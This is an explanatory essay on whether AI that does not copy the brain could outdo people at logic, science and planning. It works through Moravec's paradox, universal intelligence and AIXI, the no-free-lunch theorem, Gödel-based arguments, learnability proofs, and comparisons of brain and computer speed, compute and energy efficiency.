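# Could AI that does not imitate the human brain surpass people at logic, science and strategic planning?

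## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the unexpected order of its early successes. By 1965 computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. A few years later, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

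The best-known statement of this pattern came three years earlier, in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, have been easier for computers than tasks people find easy, such as walking.

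Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the brain carry a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", which people have not yet mastered. On this account, reasoning feels difficult because people are poorly equipped for it, not because it is especially difficult in itself. In the 1991 essay Moravec added that the parts of the brain devoted to rational thinking "are not well organized", and that nobody had noticed because there was no competition. The essay's example is the calculation of pi. William Shanks spent several years computing 707 digits by hand and published them in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" in about forty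 years, or around 2031.

Researchers still use this explanation. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a machine-learning paper, quotes the "new trick" passage to help explain why deliberate human reasoning is so slow. Critics of the explanation include the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who quotes the same passage to dispute it in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology.

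### Four premises

Two terms need fixing first. Abstract reasoning means drawing conclusions by rules that hold whatever the subject matter, as in logic, mathematics and theory building. Selection pressure means how strongly differences in a trait have affected the number of surviving offspring. The argument then runs:

1. Natural selection tunes a mental faculty in proportion to how long the faculty has existed and how much selection pressure it has been under.
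2. Logic, science and large-scale planning are recent, and selection has hardly acted on them.
3. Human performance at them is therefore far below what is possible.
4. A machine that does not have to follow the brain's design can go further.

Evolutionary biology and brain studies bear on premise 1, and a lot depends on whether selection tunes faculties one at a time. If the mind is a set of special-purpose mechanisms, each shaped by selection for one kind of problem (evolved modularity), then a recently evolved mechanism should be rough. But if the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one general learning method that can work on almost any problem (universal learning), then mathematics uses machinery that selection had refined long before anyone did mathematics, and the fact that mathematics is recent matters much less.

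Premise 2 is a historical claim, so the evidence comes from fossils, tools and comparisons with other animals. A date alone would not be enough, because planning a hunt or persuading a rival to give up a share of the meat also takes reasoning, and it matters whether people later used the same faculty to prove theorems.

Psychologists have documented people breaking the rules of logic, but this evidence is not enough to establish premise 3. It shows that people fall short of a rule, whereas the premise compares them with the best reasoner that could exist, and in most fields nobody knows how good that would be. Mathematics supplies a few ceilings, but otherwise people tend to discover how much better performance could be only when a machine achieves it, as happened in chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues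 that Magnus Carlsen, by wide agreement the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays at a much higher level is not particularly hard to write. (Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, also claims more broadly that human intelligence is not general at all, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has sharply disputed.) Before chess programs existed, no one could have said how far the champions were below the ceiling, and no one can yet say how far below it people are at choosing a research direction.

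Premise 4 draws on physical measurements, machine-learning experiments and what AI systems have done. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues that brains work under tight limits on cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory that an artificial system need not share. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, from *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, adds an argument from design. It points out that a brain cannot quickly do any computation that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence, and that people can neither inspect nor edit their own thinking procedures, while a machine could do both.

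Part of the trouble for premise 4 comes from Moravec himself. On the same page of *Mind Children*, he calls reasoning the "thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) gives the example of an inborn ability to see points, lines and symmetries, which guides people towards geometric proofs. If abstract reasoning in general depends on perception in this way, a machine without perception might be unable to do it. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) develops this worry. Children learn simple abilities before complex ones, and language models may reason unreliably because their complex skills have no simple ones underneath. The paper also points out that this worry assumes machine reasoning is built like human reasoning, so it fails if a good reasoner can be built in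 more than one way.

The premises are also less tightly linked than they appear in the list. Weak selection is a reason to expect that human reasoning has some room for improvement, but it isn't a measure of how much. Premise 4 could be true even if the evolutionary story were false, because a fast enough machine might beat a faculty that selection had refined very well. So a machine that outperforms people at logic is not by itself evidence that evolution neglected logic. The evolutionary story gains support if machines surpass people at abstract reasoning well before they surpass them at seeing and moving.

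### Erdil's two criteria

A skill's age alone does not always predict whether machines will struggle to match it. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can in conversation. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, uses this case to argue that a skill is highly tuned only if it is old enough for selection to have had time to work and being better at it was highly valuable for reproduction. Basic communication is old but does not meet the second condition, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species communicate badly. General reasoning is too recent to meet the first condition, while perception and movement meet both.

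Erdil is also more exact about what selection tunes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, so the genome cannot specify each connection. It can specify the brain's overall layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but the brain has to learn the rest from a lifetime of experience. Erdil reckoned that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. If they still lagged at some skills, the brain must have better learning methods for those skills, which one would expect to be the old, valuable ones. At other skills, a machine with more data should do better than people.

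The argument assumes, as Erdil points out, that evolution still had better designs to find as time went on. If evolution reaches a near-optimal design quickly, extra time adds little, and a recently evolved ability can be as good as an old one. Erdil takes AI's poor performance at some tasks as a sign that long evolutionary tuning does improve abilities, but calls the evidence indecisive.

The essay also offers a rough way to judge how strongly evolution has selected for an ability, which is to compare the median person with the best after equal training time. Strong selection leaves people much alike, so a wide gap suggests that selection was weak. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but Erdil thinks that productivity in mathematical research could easily vary tenfold for genetic reasons. This link between selection and variation also explains why the paradox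 seems paradoxical, since people judge a task easy when everyone does it about equally well.

From this argument, Erdil forecast that AI would take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons than to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, arts such as novels and music, and substantial parts of high-level management. Because the forecast dates from December 2024, it can be tested against later results, unlike most explanations of the paradox.

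### How closely a machine copies the brain

"AI that does not imitate the human brain" covers very different machines, and it helps to rank them by how closely they copy the brain.

Whole-brain emulation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a particular brain, is the closest form of imitation. Moravec wrote in 2000 that, given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, the job would be "a straightforward network simulation", daunting only because of the instruments and computing power it needs. Copying in such detail doesn't require the builder to understand how the brain works, but it also rules out the shortcuts that understanding would allow. An emulated person would reason with the same badly organised parts as the original, though perhaps faster.

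Brain-inspired design borrows only some of the brain's principles. Neuromorphic chips, for example, have circuits that behave somewhat like nerve cells. Neural networks, the basis of most current AI, follow the brain much more loosely. They consist of many simple units that pass signals along weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs.

A language model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, is a neural network that learns to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It imitates human writing rather than the brain. To predict the next line of a proof, it has to produce what a mathematician would have written, but it can do so through any internal process that training finds. It may therefore pick up human habits and mistakes while working quite differently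 from a human brain. Language models are also an awkward test case because they learn from the written results of thousands of years of human reasoning, so when one does well at logic, some of the credit belongs to the people whose writing it learned from.

Self-play trains a system without human examples. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. Moravec illustrated reinforcement learning in 1991 with a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef. Each collision lowers the weight on the choices that led to it, and in time the robot uses its other hand. In self-play, the system earns reward by beating copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, began with the rules and no human games.

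Hand-written search, at the far end, copies nothing in the brain. Programmers write the rules, and the machine uses them to generate and score enormous numbers of possibilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the top human chess player this way in 1997, helped by stored openings and endgames and a carefully adjusted formula for judging positions.

Real systems mix these methods. Developers now commonly apply reinforcement learning to a language model, which requires a way to score its answers. A checkable task is one whose answers a program can score quickly and reliably. Examples include games and mathematics written for a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. An open-ended task, such as choosing what to research, has no complete rules and no quick, reliable score. The distinction matters because machines may succeed at logic for reasons unrelated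 to biology. AI as Normal Technology suggests that AI does well where feedback is immediate and accurate. This explanation and Moravec's lead to different predictions about reasoning that is recent in evolutionary terms but hard to score, such as strategy or framing a new theory. Moravec's argument implies that machines will surpass people at these tasks too.

The idea that a machine might think in its own way is old. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. He conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and such a machine could fail the test. The usual illustration is the aeroplane. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, recall that would-be aviators spent centuries trying flapping wings and even beaks,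 and that progress came once engineers treated lift, stability and control as separate problems and solved them by any means available.

The Wright brothers did study birds. In a 1900 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur described how buzzards recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers planned a glider on the same principle. Orville later said that he could think of nothing original they had learned from birds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist*. Aeroplanes also haven't surpassed birds at everything, and Hayes and Ford doubt that one will ever land on a branch. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, sees a deeper limit to the analogy with flight, because flight obeys well-understood physical laws, whereas intelligence is bound up with goals and contexts. The analogy shows that copying nature can be unnecessary,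 but not that a particular alternative will work.

### What it means to surpass people

Surpassing people can mean outperforming the average person, the best individual, or the organised efforts of many people. Chess machines had surpassed the average player long before 1991, when Moravec placed the strongest of them among the world's top hundred players. Deep Blue surpassed the best individual player in 1997. "Superhuman" means better than the best individual people at a stated task. Carlsmith uses the same standard, defining advanced AI as AI that outperforms the best humans at work such as science, engineering and strategy.

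Organised science would be much harder for AI to surpass than an individual scientist. It has instruments, libraries, specialists and rivals eager to find one another's mistakes, and no individual scientist could match it either. Carlsmith grants that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, but adds that human organisations still work within the limits of human ability and that AI systems can form groups of their own. A fair comparison would therefore be between groups of AI systems and groups of people.

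The evolutionary argument is also weakest here. It concerns the reasoning ability of a single brain, and people have spent ten thousand years finding ways to compensate for that ability's defects. The methods Moravec lists are division of labour, schooling, written records and, more recently, machines. A single brain may be badly organised for science, but it doesn't follow that a thousand trained people with a library are far below what is possible.

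## Mathematical arguments about what machines can and cannot do

Computer scientists have defined a best possible reasoner. Nobody could build it, but the definition could help us judge how far people fall short of it. Other mathematical arguments, by contrast, are meant to show that machines can never match people at proving theorems, or at thinking in general.

### An ideal reasoner

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies and machines. They describe any task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward (a number from 0 to 1), and the agent replies each time with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are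 fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is its total score over all such environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that produces the next observation and reward.
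- V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.
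- Σ means that the scores are added up over every such environment that a computer program could describe.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting measure.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test because "add two each time" is much simpler.

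The definition doesn't refer to brains or to how an agent works inside. It also gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

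No person or machine can score higher than AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe, and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works out the expected reward from every possible course of action and takes the best. But no computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, working through all the possible futures would take far too long.

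AIXI is an upper limit on performance, but its existence doesn't show that any machine we could build would get closer to that limit than people do. In principle, a lookup table listing an action for every possible history up to some length could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, but it would be far too large to store.

Legg and Hutter speculate that people may not score very high on their measure compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is set up to process information from the senses. This is close to Moravec's view of the brain, but they offer it as a question that only experiments could answer, and the experiments are hard to arrange. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can get closer to the true value with more computing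 time but never finishes. The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, and Legg and Hutter concede that choosing a different computer can change which of two agents scores higher.

### No free lunch

AIXI's success depends on the weights it gives to possible environments. If every possible function is instead equally likely, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method does better than any other on inputs it has not yet seen.

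A function that reads three bits and outputs one has eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. Suppose that two learners, A and B, have seen the outputs for five of them, and that 000, 001, 010 and 011 gave 0 while 100 gave 1. The output has matched the first bit every time, so learner A expects a 1 for each of the remaining inputs, 101, 110 and 111. Learner B goes against the pattern and expects a 0 for each. The three unseen outputs could be any of eight combinations.

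| Actual outputs for 101, 110, 111 | Learner A's correct guesses | Learner B's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of guesses, including one made by tossing a coin, would also average 1.5, because each guess is right in exactly four of the eight cases.

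A learner can do better than a coin flip only if some functions are more likely than others and its assumptions, called inductive biases, favour the likely ones. Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity is one such bias. Under it, learner A would normally win because "copy the first bit" is a short program. Whether that preference is justified is a separate question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

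### The dispute over human generality

In December 2025 the theorem became part of the public argument between LeCun and Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general. LeCun had said on a podcast that the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. He argued that people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

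Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he considers brains general in Turing's sense. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and a universal one can carry out any computation that any computer can. Hassabis regards brains and the largest AI models as approximate Turing machines, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

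LeCun, Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their February 2026 paper on specialisation. They distinguish two senses in which people might be general. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, and humanity as a whole can train specialists in anything from medicine to plumbing. They reject both as evidence of generality, because both judge the range of human abilities by human standards. Their main example against the second is Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards.

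The paper responds to Hassabis's point about Turing machines by arguing that brains have finite memory, time and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. It adds that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". It then uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that an AI system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it at those. It therefore calls Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible as a goal for AI. It recommends building specialised systems for areas where human judgement is poor and accuracy matters, such as statistical inference with a great many variables.

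People can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but the same is true of computers. Eight characters of text, or 64 bits, can take about 1.8 × 10^19 values, so there are 2 to the power of 1.8 × 10^19 possible functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each value. A machine with a million terabytes of memory has only 2 to the power of 8 × 10^18 possible states, so it could represent almost none of these functions. Any argument that this limit makes people narrow applies to every machine too, so the limit can't explain why Magnus Carlsen loses to chess computers.

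Nearly all of those functions are also random noise that nobody would need to learn. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that real data are highly structured. Natural images, for example, have parts within parts, and chess moves obey the rules of chess. Some image-recognition networks do well because their design suits the structure of images. A learner therefore only has to be good at the kinds of functions found in the world, and one set of assumptions may suit many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that it can harm performance when the tasks compete.

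The theorem therefore gives little support to either side. It shows that a successful learner must have suitable assumptions, but not whether evolution gave people suitable ones for logic and science. Chess is better evidence, because we can compare how people and machines actually perform.

Hassabis's argument also limits how AI that does not imitate the brain could surpass people. If a person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation that a machine can, then a machine's advantage must come from speed, memory or better methods, not from a special kind of computation. That advantage can still be decisive, as William Shanks's years of calculating pi by hand showed.

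### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

According to another argument, people have an ability that no machine could have. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply mechanically, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

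Lucas and Penrose reason from there roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine could prove everything that a human mathematician can prove, and nothing else. Its results would be those of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, and no such machine is possible.

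The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F captures everything the mathematician can prove, then the mathematician can't prove that F is consistent either, and is in the same position as the machine.

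People also can't take their own consistency for granted. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Penrose replies that such errors are slips, which mathematicians can recognise and correct, and that their considered beliefs are sound. His 1994 book therefore includes a second version of the argument, which starts from a mathematician's confidence in that soundness. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1995 that complete confidence in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine. If so, the contradiction Penrose derives is not evidence that mathematicians aren't machines.

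More recently, Kirkpatrick (2025) argued in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* that the theory of computation was deliberately narrower than human thought, and that mathematicians prove theorems lying outside the logic of computers. There are theorems that a given system cannot prove. For example, Goodstein's theorem, a result about sequences of whole numbers, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic. But mathematicians prove it with the stronger axioms of set theory, which a program can also apply.

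Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown only that people can prove some statements that a given machine cannot. The machine could still be far better at the rest of mathematics. The computer-checked proofs that AI systems found in 2026 show that some very famous problems can be solved within a formal system. They don't refute the argument, since each proof stays within such a system.

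### Is human-like thought too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a newer argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle, but they deny that anyone could find the right program by machine learning in a realistic time.

The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples of what people do in different situations as time allows, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. In this scenario, a program that behaves like a person exists and would fit in Ingenia's computer. The standard of success is also low. If people might do any of 10 things in a situation, out of 100 possible behaviours, random guessing produces a human-like response 10% of the time.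 Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than that, and Ingenia has to find such a program only some of the time. The margin over guessing may shrink as situations take longer to describe, but not too fast. The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning.

The proof links it to a more abstract problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here one receives examples consisting of a string of bits and a one-bit answer, with a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the answer every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, meaning that the time needed by any method grows out of all proportion to the size of the problem. The link works like this:

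1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating each string as a situation and each answer as what a person would do.
3. Test the program that it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

The procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it properly. They extend this conclusion to separate abilities such as reasoning, language and perception. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and fit them together would be a fast way to make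 the whole. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from June 2026, still relies on the result.

Guerzhoy objects to step 2. The description of Ingenia's task takes its examples from human behaviour, but the proof allows examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on the arbitrary data of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the procedure would not work. The proof does show that no fast method can learn *every* such pattern, but computer scientists already knew this. For example, cryptography uses scrambling functions whose output is designed to be unlearnable.

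To show how flawed the proof is, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, though neural networks have been classifying them since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour. It might still be too hard to learn, but showing this would take an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads, because working memory holds so little, and if they use pencil and paper, a learner could study the intermediate steps. A proof would also have to allow for inductive biases,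 the assumptions a learner starts with. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, presumably because they start with helpful assumptions, and a machine might too.

The theorem also concerns a different goal from Moravec's. Ingenia is trying to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes. A machine would not need to do that to surpass people at logic. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo Zero chose its moves by predicting what a person would play.

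### Hard problems are hard for people too

Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve NP-hard problems quickly in every case. The difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it limits brains as much as computers. Van Rooij and colleagues use this limit to test theories in psychology. They think psychologists should revise any theory that requires people to solve an intractable problem.

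This limit applies to both planning and proof. Goldfeder and colleagues note that even simple formal versions of planning become intractable in the worst case, and it is NP-hard to decide whether a statement has a proof shorter than a given length. Neither people nor machines can be expected to find the best plan or the shortest proof every time. Both rely on exploiting structure in the problems they meet, and a machine could surpass people by exploiting more of it.

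If each further step in a plan doubles the work, a machine a million times faster than a person can plan only about twenty steps further in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Twenty extra steps would still be an enormous advantage against a human opponent.

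## Comparisons of speed, energy and data between brains and computers

Judging only by the speed of its parts, a machine might work a million times faster than a person. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), an essay by an AI engineer, gives the usual figures. A nerve cell can fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 100 metres a second, and signals in a chip's wires travel at about half the speed of light.

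### Speed

The brain makes up for slow parts by having many of them. A one-gigahertz processor that does one operation per clock cycle performs a billion operations a second. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so even if each passes on only one signal a second, together they pass on 100,000 times as many signals as the processor performs operations.

Fast parts matter most when each step needs the result of the step before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that this gives machines an edge. A fast processor can do the work of many slow parts by handling their tasks in turn, but adding slow parts can't speed up a calculation whose steps must come in order. A skilled designer should therefore need fewer operations in total on hardware that can run a billion steps in sequence each second than on hardware that can run a hundred. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky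 on Doom from Foom #2*, replies that successful AI instead does many operations at once. A chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it carries out one instruction per clock cycle. Today's neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do enormous numbers of multiplications at once, and these networks, like the brain, pass each input through fairly few steps.

A fast clock helps with long chains of steps, such as calculating pi, which computers have done far better than people for decades. It matters less for work that many parts can do at once. Noticing which of a thousand known results might help with a proof seems more like work of this kind.

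In practice, language models are much faster than people, but far less than a million times faster. Erdil points out that many models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours, so the model reads about 1,200 times faster. This speed allows more attempts at a problem, but success also depends on how good the attempts are and whether the system can recognise a good one.

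### A human lifetime as a training run

Erdil assumes that each synapse passes on between 1 and 100 signals a second, and that each signal does about as much as one multiplication and one addition, the basic step in an artificial neural network. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would perform 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, similar to an H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A person has lived for about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30, so a human "training run" would take 10^23 to 10^25 operations.

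The largest training runs passed that range some time ago. *What Are Data Centers Doing?* (Bhatia, 2026) gives totals for OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI estimates the total for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Operations in training | Equivalent human lifetimes to age 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 0.26 to 26 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 to 210 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 50 to 5,000 |
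| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | 100 to 10,000 |

Not every leading model is so large. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with considerably fewer. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion. One commenter there said the very largest Claude models may still have used more. Outsiders' estimates for individual models can be rough. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

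The brain's total is even rougher because it assumes that what matters in the brain happens at the synapses. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, thought this was the most likely view when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, interviewed experts on the subject. If chemical changes inside the cell also matter, the total is too low.

Counting operations also ignores the work of moving information, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring communication as well. The brain does well on that measure because its synapses both store and process information. Cannell estimated that one 2021 GPU could match the brain's rate of operations but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. Holding one would take about a thousand GPUs, which could then run about a thousand copies of it at once, though each copy would use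 far more energy than a brain.

GPT-3.5 is evidence against judging ability by total computation. It used about as much computation as a person does in a lifetime, but was far worse at research than an adult expert. The brain evidently used its computation more effectively.

### How efficient is the brain?

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but Yudkowsky has argued that it is very wasteful, in a passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). His argument extends Moravec's to the level of molecules. It starts with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the fuel used by living cells, which is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Neurons are younger and have to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) across their membranes after every signal, which makes the brain's computation about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows.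 The "software" for general intelligence is much newer than neurons, so Yudkowsky expected it to be well under 1% efficient.

The limit in question is the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. Before erasure, a memory cell may hold 0 or 1. Afterwards it holds 0 either way, so two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together to fall, so the surroundings must make up for the loss by absorbing heat. At body temperature the minimum heat is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.02 electronvolts.

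Cannell thought this minimum far too low for any computer that people know how to build. *Brain Efficiency* adds three energy requirements. Keeping a bit reliable despite random jostling by heat takes about 1 electronvolt. A synapse does the equivalent of a multiplication using a current of many charged particles, which takes thousands of electronvolts at useful precision. Wires also need energy, and Cannell treats each wire as a row of tiny segments that use energy to copy the bit from one to the next. By this accounting, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

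DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes all three:

- A computer can in principle recover part of the energy that holds a bit steady, so even a very reliable erasure need cost only the Landauer minimum.
- Physics does not require multiplication by electric current. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, at a minimum of about 0.32 electronvolts.
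- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

The digital figure especially weakens Cannell's argument. He had objected that a millionfold energy saving would leave only about 1 electronvolt for each synaptic signal, which he considered too little, but DaemonicSigil's multiplication would need no more than that.

Two other critics disputed Cannell's claim that wires must lose at least 10 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, pointed out that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so there is no row of separate bits to copy. A commenter called spxtr calculated the loss in a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal, as about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's minimum.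 Wires inside chips do lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, as Cannell's model predicted, but spxtr attributed this to engineering constraints, not a law of physics.

Both calculations appear in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), which reports the result of a small prize for checking the essay. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Erdil each won $150, and Cannell contributed some of the money. The judge, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, awarded the prizes for new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. However, the judge became much more sceptical and called the model of wires "likely invalid".

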